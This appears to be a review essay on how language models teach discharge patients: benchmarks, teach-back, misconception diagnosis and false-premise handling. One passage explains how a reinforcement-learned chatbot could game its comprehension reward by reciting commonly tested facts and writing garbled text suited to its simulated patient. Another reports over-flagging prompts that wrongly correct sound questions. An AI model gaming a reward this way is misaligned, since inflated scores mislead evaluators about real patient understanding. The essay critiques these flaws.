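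The patient's personality made a large difference to comprehension scores. Every model did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 0.55 to 0.29. Qwen3-4B's scores varied least, from 0.51 to 0.59. Many of the low scores with distrustful patients occurred because the patient could not restate the diagnosis.

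Distrustful patients did not necessarily learn less, since the design allows other explanations for their lower scores. Some sessions ended early but still counted towards the score. With GPT-5.5, this happened in about 16 percent of sessions with distrustful patients and 1 percent of those with neutral ones. But even if every unfinished session had scored zero, the average would have fallen only from 0.80 to about 0.67. GPT-5.5 also did not leave out much more of the plan with distrustful patients, since its topic score ranged only from 0.64 to 0.73 across the five personalities.

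Much of the remaining gap may come from how the patient behaves during the test. The distrustful persona challenges the clinician's expertise, refuses questions that seem intrusive and trusts friends and online searches more, and it stays in place for the comprehension questions. A patient who replies "you people say it's my heart, but I doubt it" has understood the diagnosis and rejected it, and another may refuse to answer. The judge could mark either response as a failure of comprehension. An educator would need to distinguish disbelief or refusal from a failure to understand, because explaining the diagnosis again in simpler words won't help a patient who already understood it.

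Jang and colleagues suggest that the differences between educators show the value of persuasive strategies such as teach-back. That is possible, but they did not measure how often educators asked patients to restate what they had been told. Checking understanding also may not persuade a patient who disbelieves the doctor.

### Results by health literacy

Half the simulated patients in DischargeBench have low health literacy and half have high, but the published comprehension scores are broken down by personality and diagnosis, not by literacy, so readers can't compare comprehension between the two groups. The only result the appendices give by literacy is the share of sessions that failed to finish, which was 8.2 percent for high-literacy patients and 5.6 percent for low-literacy ones. These rates are weak evidence of how well the models teach, because most of the failures came from the simulated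 patient breaking character.

*DischargeSim*, an earlier benchmark by Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), had 18 models teach patients played by GPT-4o-mini, using 49 discharge notes. The patients varied in literacy, education and emotional style. DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations and the summaries the teaching models wrote afterwards, and the patients took a multiple-choice exam.

Educators generally got higher ratings for language, human-centered communication and strategy when the patient had high literacy. In the Qwen2.5 family, this gap tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.80, p = 0.053, based on only six models). The accuracy and completeness of the written summaries changed little with the patient's literacy. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, in contrast, found that less educated users got less accurate answers. The results may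 differ because the educators in DischargeSim had the patient's note to work from.

Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to larger models being better at tailoring their replies to high-literacy patients. They also mention that these patients give clearer and better-structured input, which suggests a simpler explanation, since the judge reads both sides of the conversation and a patient who asks precise questions gives any educator more to respond to. Either way, the ratings measure how the educators communicated and do not establish whether low-literacy patients understood less.

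### Whether models ask for a restatement

DischargeBench can't show whether models start teach-back unprompted, because its prompt includes an instruction to confirm comprehension. The instruction doesn't specify a method, so a model could comply by asking the patient to explain the plan or by asking "Does that make sense?"

DischargeSim lists checking understanding as one of many strategies for educators. Yao and colleagues print two sample conversations about the same back operation, one led by Qwen2.5-72B and the other by Qwen2.5-32B. Neither model asks the patient to explain anything back. They ask whether there are any questions and "How does that sound?", and the patient says it sounds fine.

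At one point, the 72B educator's message listing the patient's drugs breaks off at diazepam, a muscle relaxant. The patient says it understands the medications and their purposes, then asks about the diazepam. The educator explains that drug and moves on without checking what the patient had understood about the first two. A real patient who was too embarrassed to ask would have gone home without the explanation.

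Two conversations are too few to establish how often models use teach-back, but the wider ratings also suggest that models are better at giving patients information than at gathering it from them. GPT-5-mini had the highest average of the 18 models for covering the content, 4.96 out of 5, but averaged only 3.06 for gathering information from the patient. The judge's instructions describe a score in that range as eliciting minimal patient input. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average for strategy, 4.01, but averaged only 3.50 for gathering information.

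None of the three papers separately scores whether educators change their explanation after a patient gets something wrong, and a test at the end of the session is a poor substitute. If the simulated patient gives a wrong dose and the educator repeats its original sentence word for word, the patient can still answer the final question correctly, because the right dose now appears in the transcript twice. A direct test would have the patient make a predetermined mistake at a fixed point, then compare the educator's next explanation with its first.

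### Training a chatbot on what patients understood

Comprehension scores can also be used to train a model to educate patients. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes NoteAid-Chatbot, built from LLaMA 3.2-3B-Instruct, which may be small enough to run on mobile devices. The first author of DischargeBench led the chatbot's development before working on that benchmark.

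The training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate synthetic conversations between an educator and a patient, which GPT-4o-mini had written from 8,000 invented discharge notes. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. For each note, the chatbot held a conversation with a patient played by GPT-4o-mini, which then took a multiple-choice test on the note. The chatbot's reward was the share of questions that the patient got right:

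R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ÷ T

Here T is the number of questions in the test, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the patient answers six of eight questions correctly, the reward is 0.75. The proximal policy optimization algorithm then makes the chatbot more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring conversations, while limiting how much each update can change it.

A chatbot could earn more reward by working out what each patient doesn't know and spending its time on that. Because the tests cover the same six topics for every note, it could also earn more by learning which facts usually come up and stating them all, without estimating anything about the patient. The first stage had already pushed it toward this second approach, because it learned from synthetic conversations written under instructions that the test questions be asked and answered in the dialogue.

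The chatbot could also learn to write in ways that suit GPT-4o-mini. Its replies got shorter during training while the patient's scores rose, and Jang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information was lowering the scores. Shorter replies may well help human patients too, but some of the chatbot's other habits would not. One printed reply runs its words together as "near-the-incised-area-sostaying-cautious-is-vital-right-now!?", and another lists "isn't feeling fatigued anymore quickly enough" as something worth tracking. A language model may be able to extract the fact it needs from sentences like these, and as long as it can, the reward doesn't penalize them.

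The chatbot's questions have the same weakness as the educators' in DischargeSim. Its printed replies end with checks such as "Got that covered?" and "does that sound right to you?", which a confused patient can answer with a yes. The reward does little to encourage better questions. If GPT-4o-mini can consult the conversation while it takes the test, it also wouldn't benefit from the rehearsal that teach-back gives people.

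The reward also depends only on the final score. The chatbot gets the same reward for a patient who already knew six answers as for one who learned all six from the conversation. The reward would do more to encourage tracking what patients know if it subtracted the score from a test taken before the conversation. It would also help to use patients who start with different false beliefs, and to allow too few turns to explain everything. A chatbot that recited the same facts to every patient would then do worse than one that found out which facts each patient had wrong.

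### What a simulated patient can fail to know

All of these scores depend on a simulated patient not knowing things that the model playing it probably knows. Llama-3.3-70B was trained on a vast amount of text, which must have included many statements that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Telling the model to play someone with low health literacy changes what it writes, but the fact is still stored in the model.

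DischargeBench solves part of this problem by deleting clinical details. A model can't work out from general medical knowledge which clinic a patient has to visit next week, so a correct answer to that question must come from the conversation. The deletion helps less with the question about warning signs, because a model that has read "knee replacement" can guess that fever and a swollen, leaking wound are reasons to go back. The simulated patient is instructed to answer only from the conversation, but it may not fully comply. The conversation also includes the simulated patient's own turns, which it wrote while its prompt still contained the diagnosis.

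The exam in DischargeSim is easier to pass without learning anything. Each question has a correct answer, a plausible distractor and an irrelevant option meant to look out of place. A patient who rules out the irrelevant option and guesses between the other two will average 50 percent. Patients taught by the weakest educator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 52.87 percent, even though the checklist it produced after the conversation matched only 4.18 percent of the reference. Patients taught by GPT-5-mini scored 84.89 percent. If patients could always rule out the irrelevant option, that score would mean they knew about 70 percent of the answers and guessed the rest.

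Difficult language should also make a good simulated patient harder to teach, especially one with low literacy. The DischargeBench results give some reason to doubt that it does. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano spoke at a reading level above grade 10, well over the target of grades 6 to 8, and scored 0.67 and 0.59 for patient comprehension. The four Qwen3 and MedGemma models stayed between grades 6.5 and 7.9, yet none scored above 0.55. The GPT models may have explained more of what mattered, which could outweigh any harm from harder words. Still, half of these patients were supposed to struggle with ordinary prescription labels. Comparing comprehension scores for low- and high-literacy patients with each educator would help settle the question.

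Two emergency physicians found the simulated patients convincing. Each held conversations in 48 cases and rated the patient's personality, education, literacy, recall and medical coherence. On every criterion, they agreed or strongly agreed at least 91 percent of the time that the portrayal was right. Personality drew the most disagreement, at 8 percent. But for literacy, the physicians rated whether the patient's language reflected its assigned level, so their ratings would not detect a patient that sounded confused about a prescription it fully understood.

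Physicians also checked the judge's marking of comprehension in 25 cases. Kappa was 0.62 between the judge and the physicians, compared with 0.82 among the physicians. This agreement is good enough for rough comparisons between models, but it doesn't show whether the simulated patient's answers resemble a real patient's. Jang and colleagues say they have not yet validated the benchmark against real patient education, and they recommend it only as a screening step before tests with people.

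In 7.6 percent of the GPT-5.5 sessions that the supervisor had approved as complete, the simulated patient revealed that it was an AI. The researchers kept these sessions in the scores.

The prompts for these simulated patients can also bias a test of teach-back itself. DischargeBench's description of low health literacy characterizes such patients as responding significantly better to verbal teach-back than to written instructions. If an educator got better results with low-literacy patients by using teach-back, the improvement might come from the patient model following this line of its prompt.

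### A small test with human learners

To test NoteAid-Chatbot with people, Jang and colleagues recruited 13 students to play patients. Each spent 15 minutes in a text chat learning about a discharge note that only the educator could see. The educator was the chatbot for four students, an expert for four, and a fellow student without expertise for five. The 13 students then answered multiple-choice questions about the note.

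The students taught by the expert got 75.0 percent right, those taught by the chatbot 71.9 percent, and those taught by a non-expert 65.0 percent. The groups are far too small to support Jang and colleagues' description of the chatbot as better than non-expert humans. The difference between the chatbot and the non-experts is less than one question on a ten-question test, and one student with a good memory could account for it. These questions also had an irrelevant option, so guessing could again have produced scores of around 50 percent.

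Unlike real patients, the students were learning about someone else's illness, so they had no mistaken ideas about their own symptoms and no routine for taking the tablets. Their average scores on a short version of TOFHLA were between 33 and 36 out of 36. Almost any clear explanation would probably have worked for them, so a chatbot that never noticed a misunderstanding could have done nearly as well as one that did.

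## How a misconception is recognised in what the patient says back

An AI can check a patient's restatement by comparing it with the care plan and marking whatever doesn't match. It can also work out which belief would lead someone to restate the plan that way, and only this second method requires a model of the patient.

Suppose a man with asthma has two inhalers. He is supposed to take a steroid inhaler (the "preventer") every morning and evening, because it slowly calms the airways and prevents attacks. He is supposed to use a blue salbutamol inhaler (the "reliever") when he is short of breath, because it opens the airways within minutes. When the nurse asks him to explain the plan in his own words, he says, "I use the steroid inhaler when I get short of breath."

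### Flagging the error and explaining it

A mismatch detector would break the plan into items, such as drug, dose and timing, and look for each one in the patient's answer, without needing to infer what he believes. It would flag the timing, because the plan specifies morning and evening, but he answered "when I get short of breath". The comprehension score in DischargeBench works roughly this way.

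A diagnosis is a claim about what the patient believes, most likely that his preventer inhaler is a reliever. From that belief, the nurse can predict that he will stop the steroid inhaler when he feels well and use it during an attack, when it works too slowly to help, though he has said neither. She can then explain what he has misunderstood, whereas the flag gives her a reason to repeat the timing.

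Many patients confuse the two kinds of inhaler. In a survey of asthma patients in Nepal, *Assessment of knowledge on self-management and level of asthma control among patients*, 37.2 percent answered that maintenance medicines make you breathe better right after you take them, and 24.1 percent made the reverse mistake, answering that rescue medicines help prevent future flare-ups. In Brazil, *Level of asthma control and its relationship with medication use* found that some patients used an inhaled steroid alone to relieve symptoms.

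However, other beliefs could produce the same sentence. *No symptoms, no asthma* (Halm, Mora and Leventhal, 2006) linked poor self-management to the belief that asthma is present only during symptoms. According to Pharmacy Times' *Patients Do Not Believe Disease Is Chronic* (2006), 53 percent of the 198 hospitalized adults in the study held this belief. A patient who holds it may know that the steroid works slowly but see nothing to treat between attacks.

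A factory worker interviewed for *Sociocultural influences on asthma self‐management in a multicultural society*, a Malaysian study, mistakenly believed that the blue inhaler opens the lungs and that the red one, a steroid, has to close them again 15 minutes later. The man in the example might also have left something out. Perhaps he takes the steroid every day and adds more when he is breathless, much like a patient in the English study *Qualitative study of patients experiences and perceptions of stepping down asthma medication* who "just used both my inhalers more" when their chest tightened.

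These beliefs lead to different behavior:

| What he believes | On a day without symptoms | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The steroid inhaler relieves breathlessness | Skips the steroid | Uses the steroid first |
| He has asthma only when he has symptoms | Skips the steroid | Uses the blue inhaler and restarts the steroid |
| The steroid closes lungs that the blue inhaler has opened | Skips the steroid | Uses the blue inhaler, then the steroid |
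| He needs the steroid daily, and more of it when breathless | Takes the steroid | Uses both |

A mismatch detector would flag the timing in every case. The nurse could identify the man who takes extra doses by asking what he does on a good day, and the one who takes the preventer for a reliever by asking which inhaler he picks up first in an attack. To tell the other two apart, she would probably have to ask what the patient thinks the steroid does. Each patient needs a different explanation. Telling the factory worker that the steroid doesn't open the lungs, for example, wouldn't help, because the worker already believes that.

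A mismatch detector can still make mistakes if it has the wrong treatment plan. *Symptom-driven inhaled corticosteroid/long-acting beta-agonist therapy for adult patients with asthma* is the protocol for a trial in which patients who don't keep to a daily inhaler use a combined steroid and bronchodilator when they have symptoms. Under that plan, what the man said would be correct.

Beliefs also predict behavior only weakly. *The Significance of Asthma Follow-Up Consultations for Adherence to Asthma Medication* compared patients' beliefs with the prescriptions they filled. Patients who thought their medication was necessary tended to fill more prescriptions, but the correlation was only 0.21, so belief accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. Patients with better-controlled asthma tended to see their medication as less necessary (a correlation of −0.17). That fits the prediction that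 people stop when they feel well, though some of these patients may have needed less medication. A belief about one inhaler might predict behavior better than a general sense of necessity, but forgetting, cost and habit could still affect what patients do even when a misconception is correctly identified.

### Omissions, slips and parroting

Some of the errors that a mismatch detector flags are omissions or slips rather than false beliefs. If the man says only that the blue inhaler is for breathlessness, he has omitted the steroid. He may not know about it, or he may think it too obvious to mention, and the nurse can ask. If he said "steroid" when he meant "blue", he would probably correct himself when she read his sentence back to him. If he held a misconception, he would stand by the sentence, and the same error would show up in his other answers.

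Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, make a similar distinction in medical education between misconceptions, momentary lapses and "bottlenecks", where students struggle because the material is hard and not because they believe something false. The English patient who used both inhalers more had something like a bottleneck, and admitted to not being sure it was the right thing to do. The patient had no false belief to correct, so a plain explanation might have been enough.

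Parroting is harder to catch because the answer is correct. The man could say "I take the steroid inhaler every morning and evening" and still believe that it relieves breathlessness. *Asthma beliefs among mothers and children from different ethnic origins*, a study in Amsterdam, describes something similar. Most participants seemed to think that asthma comes and goes, yet the younger children took their steroids every day because their parents told them to. Such a child could easily pass teach-back. The researchers saw the belief and the skipped doses more often among adolescents, who found their mothers' reminders patronizing.

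### How much a correct answer shows

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for computer tutors, gives a way to calculate how far a correct answer should raise the nurse's confidence. It keeps an estimate, P, of the probability that a learner knows something, and updates it after each answer. It allows for two kinds of misleading answer: a learner who knows may slip, with probability s, and one who doesn't may guess correctly, with probability g. After a correct answer, the new estimate is:

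P(knows | correct) = P × (1 − s) ÷ [P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × g]

Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the man understands what the steroid is for, and that the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.25. The chance that he understands and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that he doesn't understand but answers correctly is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If he answers correctly, the estimate that he understands rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.51, or 0.71.

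If he can repeat her words, the chance of a correct answer without understanding rises to 0.7. The second product becomes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the estimate is 0.36 ÷ 0.78, or 0.46. She has learned very little, because her estimate was already 0.40 before he answered.

When the right answer is easy to parrot, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one. A wrong answer lowers the estimated probability that the patient understands from 0.40 to 0.08 if the guess rate is 0.25, and to 0.18 if the guess rate is 0.7. An easily parroted question can therefore reveal a misunderstanding, but it can do little to rule one out.

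The full model also includes a learning step, in which each explanation gives a learner who doesn't know the point some chance of picking it up. If that chance is 0.3, the estimated probability that a patient knows the point rises from 0.08 to 0.36 after the nurse explains it again, before he has said anything. The rise is based only on an assumption about how well explanations work, so teach-back needs another check after the correction.

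Knowledge tracing of this kind can't diagnose a particular false belief, because it has one number for each piece of knowledge and would count all the false beliefs in the table equally as "doesn't know". To separate them, the model would need a probability for each belief and a prediction of how someone with that belief would answer. Later systems try to predict which wrong option a student will choose, but *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reports that their accuracy often peaks at around 65 to 70 percent. Multiple-choice answers contain little information about slips and guesses.

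### Choosing the question

It is better to ask questions that a patient is unlikely to answer correctly without understanding. If the nurse repeats a question that the patient can answer by echoing her words, and gets another correct answer, the estimated probability that the patient understands rises only from 0.46 to 0.52. Even that is too high, because someone who could repeat her words once can do it again. A correct answer to a new question with a guess rate of 0.25 would raise the estimate to 0.76.

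She can do better still by asking a question he would get wrong if he had the suspected misconception. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. A student works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct. The same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is 3. If such a question had brought the guess rate down to 0.05, one correct answer would have raised the estimate for the man from 0.40 to 0.92.

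For the man with the inhalers, "When do you take the steroid?" is a poor question because he can answer it by repeating the instructions. The nurse could ask, "You've felt fine for three weeks. What will you do with the steroid inhaler tomorrow morning?" She could also ask which inhaler he would pick up if he woke at night short of breath, and how soon he would expect it to work. These questions only help if she hasn't already given him the answers, so it makes sense to save at least one situation for the check and leave it out of the explanation. This matters even more with a chatbot, because its whole explanation stays on the patient's screen.

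A question can be too elaborate. If its scenario confuses patients who do understand, the slip rate goes up. With a slip rate of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.25, a correct answer raises the estimated probability that the patient understands from 0.40 to only 0.65, and wrong answers become less informative too.

### How well models diagnose learners

Most of the evidence on diagnosing misconceptions comes from students. Imran and Bulathwela tested whether models could find misconceptions behind correct answers, using real responses from an online mathematics platform. Each response had a multiple-choice answer and a written explanation. The explanations averaged 16 words, about as much as a patient might say in teach-back. In the test set, 61 of 3,702 responses combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning.

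A small classifier trained on the task found 57 percent of them. It missed the rest mostly because it relied on the chosen answer instead of the explanation, a very simple form of cue-following. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 70 percent, and its open-weight Gemma 4 26B found 84 percent. But Gemma also wrongly flagged 18 percent of the students whose reasoning was sound, which amounts to about 400 false alarms for 51 hits.

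The ratio looks so bad partly because hidden misconceptions were rare. If one in five correct restatements hid a misconception, slightly more than half of the alarms would be right at the same error rates. Nobody knows what the proportion is for patients. False alarms also do less harm in a conversation than in a report to a teacher, because the model only has to ask one more question. Imran and Bulathwela propose asking such follow-up questions, but no students have yet answered the ones their system writes.

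Gemma had a mark scheme describing the expected method, much as a discharge educator has the care plan. In one check without the mark scheme, Gemma found just as many misconceptions, but its false alarms rose from 18.0 to 25.4 percent. The mark scheme helped Gemma recognise sound reasoning but not find flawed reasoning, which bears directly on the difference between matching and diagnosis.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *MisconceptDialogue* that skill at detecting errors did not predict skill at diagnosing them. They tested five small open-weight models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral-7B was the best at telling right from wrong in a set of tutoring dialogues that contained both, but the worst at choosing the misconception from a list of 55, with at most 25.5 percent correct. Qwen3.5-9B was the best at diagnosis, with 54.5 percent correct, but middling at detection.

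Detection got worse when the models were given the full dialogue instead of only the last response. They labeled 79.7 percent of responses incorrect, up from 55.8 percent, and recognized only 20 percent of the correct ones, down from 44 percent. A model that checks teach-back at the end of a long visit could have the same bias and correct patients who have understood.

Lee and colleagues also gave the tutor models either the right diagnosis or a deliberately wrong one. The simulated students then solved a new problem 76.6 percent of the time after the right diagnosis and 80.8 percent after the wrong one, but the difference was not significant. Either the tutors ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students, played by GPT-5-mini, recovered no matter what the tutor told them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that diagnosis doesn't matter for real learners.

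Current frontier models do much better on cleaner problems. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) gave 13 models 60 short programming questions, each with a wrong answer that followed from a known misconception. GPT-5.6 Sol named the misconception in its own words in 91.7 percent of cases and picked it from a list of 30 in 98.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 86.7 and 96.7 percent.

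Yeltekin also tested the other direction, from belief to behavior, by having the models answer as a student with the misconception would. Predicting that the man will skip his steroid when he feels well requires the same step. Opus 5 gave the answer that fit the misconception 96.7 percent of the time. Qwen3-coder:30b could name about 70 percent of the misconceptions but gave the matching answer only 45.0 percent of the time, and otherwise mostly gave the correct one. In its reasoning, it started with the false belief and then switched to solving the problem. A model like this could name a patient's mistake and still predict that he will follow the plan.

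These scores probably overstate what the models could do with patients, because the questions were written so that the wrong answer would point to the misconception. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, wrote them, and people reviewed them. The inhaler sentence, by contrast, could reflect at least three misconceptions. The same model's score also varies with the material. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 53.3 percent of the time from Yeltekin's 30 programming misconceptions, but 35.9 percent from the 55 mathematics misconceptions that Lee and colleagues used.

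Mitton and colleagues used 922 real conversations in which human tutors had judged which misconception the student probably had. The conversations covered 546 different misconceptions, most of which occurred only once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had to choose from the whole list, it did worse than simple keyword matching on measures that reward ranking the right one first. It did better when it first described the misconception in its own words, searched the list for similar descriptions and then reranked the results.

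Some of the model's wrong diagnoses sounded plausible. For a student who believed that dividing by a decimal is the same as dividing by its reciprocal, the model proposed that the student rounds small decimals to 0. Both misconceptions involve decimals, but they call for different lessons. In another conversation, a student had answered that 7² is 14. The tutor recorded that the student confuses squaring with doubling, while a model suggested that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both explanations fit the answer, but asking for 7³ would help to distinguish them, since multiplying by the exponent gives 21.

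### Medical students and patients

Parker and Zavala-Cerna provide the closest evidence from medicine. They analyzed quizzes from online courses for medical students in Mexico and gave GPT-4o each difficult question with the most common wrong answer and the lecture transcript. The model suggested misconceptions the students might have, such as the mistaken belief that a buffer keeps the concentrations of its acid and base constant. Experts rated the suggestions for 45 of 48 questions "Excellent" and the other three "Good".

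The agreement is strong, but it is only about whether a student might reasonably hold the misconception. The raters, one for immunology and one for physiology, were both co-authors, and nobody asked the students what they had been thinking. By that standard, a model could explain the inhaler sentence with any of the false beliefs in the table and earn full marks, even though at most one of them might be what the man believes. The method also describes what a whole class tends to get wrong, which is useful for planning a lecture but of little use for understanding an individual.

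No published study appears to have had a language model diagnose misconceptions from patients' real teach-back answers and then checked the diagnoses. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) reviews work on teach-back in dentistry and finds no validated scoring of comprehension and no analysis of error patterns. The studies it covers relied on yes-or-no confirmation, patients' confidence, clinicians' impressions and later behavior. The simulations of hospital discharge don't provide such a check either, and Yao and colleagues leave feedback from real patients to future work.

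A suitable study could use ordinary methods. Researchers could record what asthma patients say in teach-back, have a model name the belief behind each answer and predict what the patient will do on days without symptoms, and then interview the patients about their beliefs. Electronic monitors on the inhalers would show whether the predictions were correct. The model would have to do better than simply predicting that every patient will skip doses. That prediction could be right more often than not, since 40 to 80 percent of asthma patients don't use their maintenance inhaler as prescribed, according to the symptom-driven trial's protocol.

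## How models respond to a patient's false belief

Suppose the man with the two inhalers asks a chatbot, "How many puffs of my steroid inhaler should I take when I get short of breath?" His question takes for granted that the steroid relieves breathlessness, though he never says so. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and the chatbot has to respond to it as well as to the question.

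The model could accept the patient's assumption and tell him how many puffs to take. It could also give correct advice without addressing the belief, such as "Take your steroid inhaler every morning and evening." He might agree with that and still take extra puffs whenever he is breathless. Or it could tell him that he seems to expect the steroid to open his airways quickly, and explain that the steroid works too slowly for that and that he should use the blue inhaler in an attack. It could then ask which inhaler he would pick up if he woke at night wheezing. Only this last reply completes the teach-back loop. Real replies often mix these approaches, for example by correcting the belief and then giving a number of puffs.

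### What a correction reveals about the model

A model needs medical knowledge to correct the man, but it doesn't need to represent what he believes. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, describe the usual method for handling false presuppositions. The model extracts the assumptions from the question, checks each one against its own knowledge or retrieved documents, and writes an answer based on the results. These steps would produce the same correction if a pharmacist had typed the question to test the chatbot.

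Better evidence would come from replies that depend on who holds the false belief. For example, a student nurse might ask why so many patients use their steroid inhaler when they get short of breath. A model that reacts to the false idea wherever it appears will teach her how to use an inhaler, whereas one that attributes beliefs to people should recognise that she is asking about the patients' mistake. The second kind of model should also ask the man whether he skips the steroid on good days. One such reply would not be conclusive, since medical texts about misused steroid inhalers often mention skipped doses too. Most of the studies below test only whether the model corrects the factual error.

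### False assumptions in patients' questions

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) began with 25 real questions from a cancer support website. Three cancer physicians rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers higher than those of licensed medical social workers (4.13 against 3.20 out of 5), but noticed that models often answered a question without correcting a mistake in it. In one example, a person says that their mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions have said she will get no treatment, then asks what to expect. The model describes palliative and hospice care, although even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

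The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models write patients' questions based on them. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet then answered the questions in separate runs, and the researchers kept those where the model's answer missed the false assumption. Physicians checked a selection of these, leaving 585 questions. GPT-5 fully corrected the assumption in 42.1 percent of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 41.4 percent and Claude-4-Sonnet in 40.0 percent.

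These rates can't be used to estimate how often a real patient's mistake goes uncorrected, because the test includes only questions that some model failed. They are more useful for comparing kinds of mistake. All the models did badly when the patient assumed that no treatment was available or that a side effect was inevitable. GPT-5's lead came mainly from questions where the patient blamed the wrong cause for a symptom, underestimated a risk, or assumed that having no symptoms meant having no disease.

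In some of the questions, someone other than the person asking holds the false belief. One person wants advice on social situations for an uncle with colorectal cancer, who believes he will have to wear a colostomy bag forever. Many patients don't need a permanent bag, but the uncle needs to hear this, and a thoughtful reply might help the relative raise it with him. The scoring measures only whether the reply corrects the assumption, so a model can get full marks without working out whose belief it is.

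In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) selected 1,103 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients' questions. In each exchange, the clinician had corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one the patient asked. They gave 100 of the patients' questions to five models and had GPT-5 judge whether each reply addressed at least one false assumption and whether it still supplied what the patient had asked for. Physicians wrote the criteria for the second judgment separately for each question. For example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin for diabetes has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs someone to examine the toe urgently, so any instructions for removing the splinter count against the model.

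The researchers also repeated the test after giving each model a list of the false assumptions that the clinician had corrected.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption (%) | Still supplied what was asked (%) | Still supplied it when given the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 50 | 74 | 39 |
| MedGemma-27b-it | 71 | 74 | 40 |
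| Qwen-3-32B | 72 | 80 | 49 |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies and at least 38 of Claude Opus 4.5's must fall in both of the first two columns. GPT-5 warned the woman with diabetes not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then told her how to remove it. Physicians also reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5 percent of the text.

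The last column suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. When given the list, the models addressed a false assumption in 92 to 100 percent of replies, yet GPT-5 supplied what the patient had asked for in 60 percent. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to treat helpfulness as answering the question asked. Alternatively, the model may respond separately to the error and to the request, without predicting what the patient will do after reading both. A doctor who predicted that would hesitate to put splinter instructions below a warning. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, because a model could represent the patient's belief accurately and still have learned to comply.

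The study also has no human baseline. The researchers chose only cases where the clinician had redirected the patient, so we don't know how often clinicians go along with a false premise.

### The cost of looking for mistakes

In MedRedFlag, telling models to look for false assumptions before answering had little effect on how often their replies addressed them (GPT-5 went from 88 to 85 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 from 78 to 84). The instruction did make the models less likely to provide what the patient had asked for, and Qwen-3-32B had the largest fall, from 80 to 56 percent. Adding passages retrieved from medical texts made all five models worse at addressing false assumptions, but also less likely to provide what the patient had asked for.

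Zhu and colleagues got a much bigger improvement with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its failures. A cautionary prompt tuned with GEPA raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on Cancer-Myth from 41 to 88 percent. But the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 68 percent on 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false assumption, even though the tuning examples had included such questions. Adding an agent to watch for false assumptions to a team of GPT-4o agents raised the team's score on Cancer-Myth from 2 to 81 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the 150 questions from 90 to 35 percent.

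Whether this is a good trade depends on how many questions contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues combine the two scores in proportion:

overall score = p × score on questions with a false assumption + (1 − p) × score on sound questions

In a hand-labeled sample of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, about 13 percent contained false assumptions. At that rate, the tuned prompt would lower Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall accuracy from about 89 to 71 percent. The prompt would break even only if about 37 percent of questions contained a false assumption, or if missing a false assumption did roughly four times as much harm as correcting a patient who was right.

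Either condition could well hold in medicine. Wang and colleagues expect lay people to make more false assumptions in specialist fields, and a patient who forgoes treatment for lymphoma is harmed far more than one who reads an unnecessary caveat. The results on the 150 sound questions also exaggerate the drawback, because those questions probably look more suspicious than ordinary ones. Models wrote them to contain a false assumption, and physicians then judged that they did not. On five standard medical benchmarks, the tuned prompt lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores by between 4 and 10 points.

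Wang and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the fact-checking step. They gave Gemini-3-Flash assumptions that people had already extracted from the cancer questions, and it only had to judge each one true or false. It rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It accepted only 25 of the true ones with reasoning switched on, and 36 with web search. It did much better on general knowledge, where it accepted 74 percent of true assumptions without outside help.

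A model that called everything false would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up entirely of questions that contain false beliefs, so the benchmark also needs patients who are right, as a control. The small models that Lee and colleagues tested on tutoring dialogues had a similar bias against correct answers.

### Agreeing to a false request

Sometimes a patient asks a model to explain something that isn't true. For instance, a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models with requests that treated a drug's two names as different drugs, using 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name.

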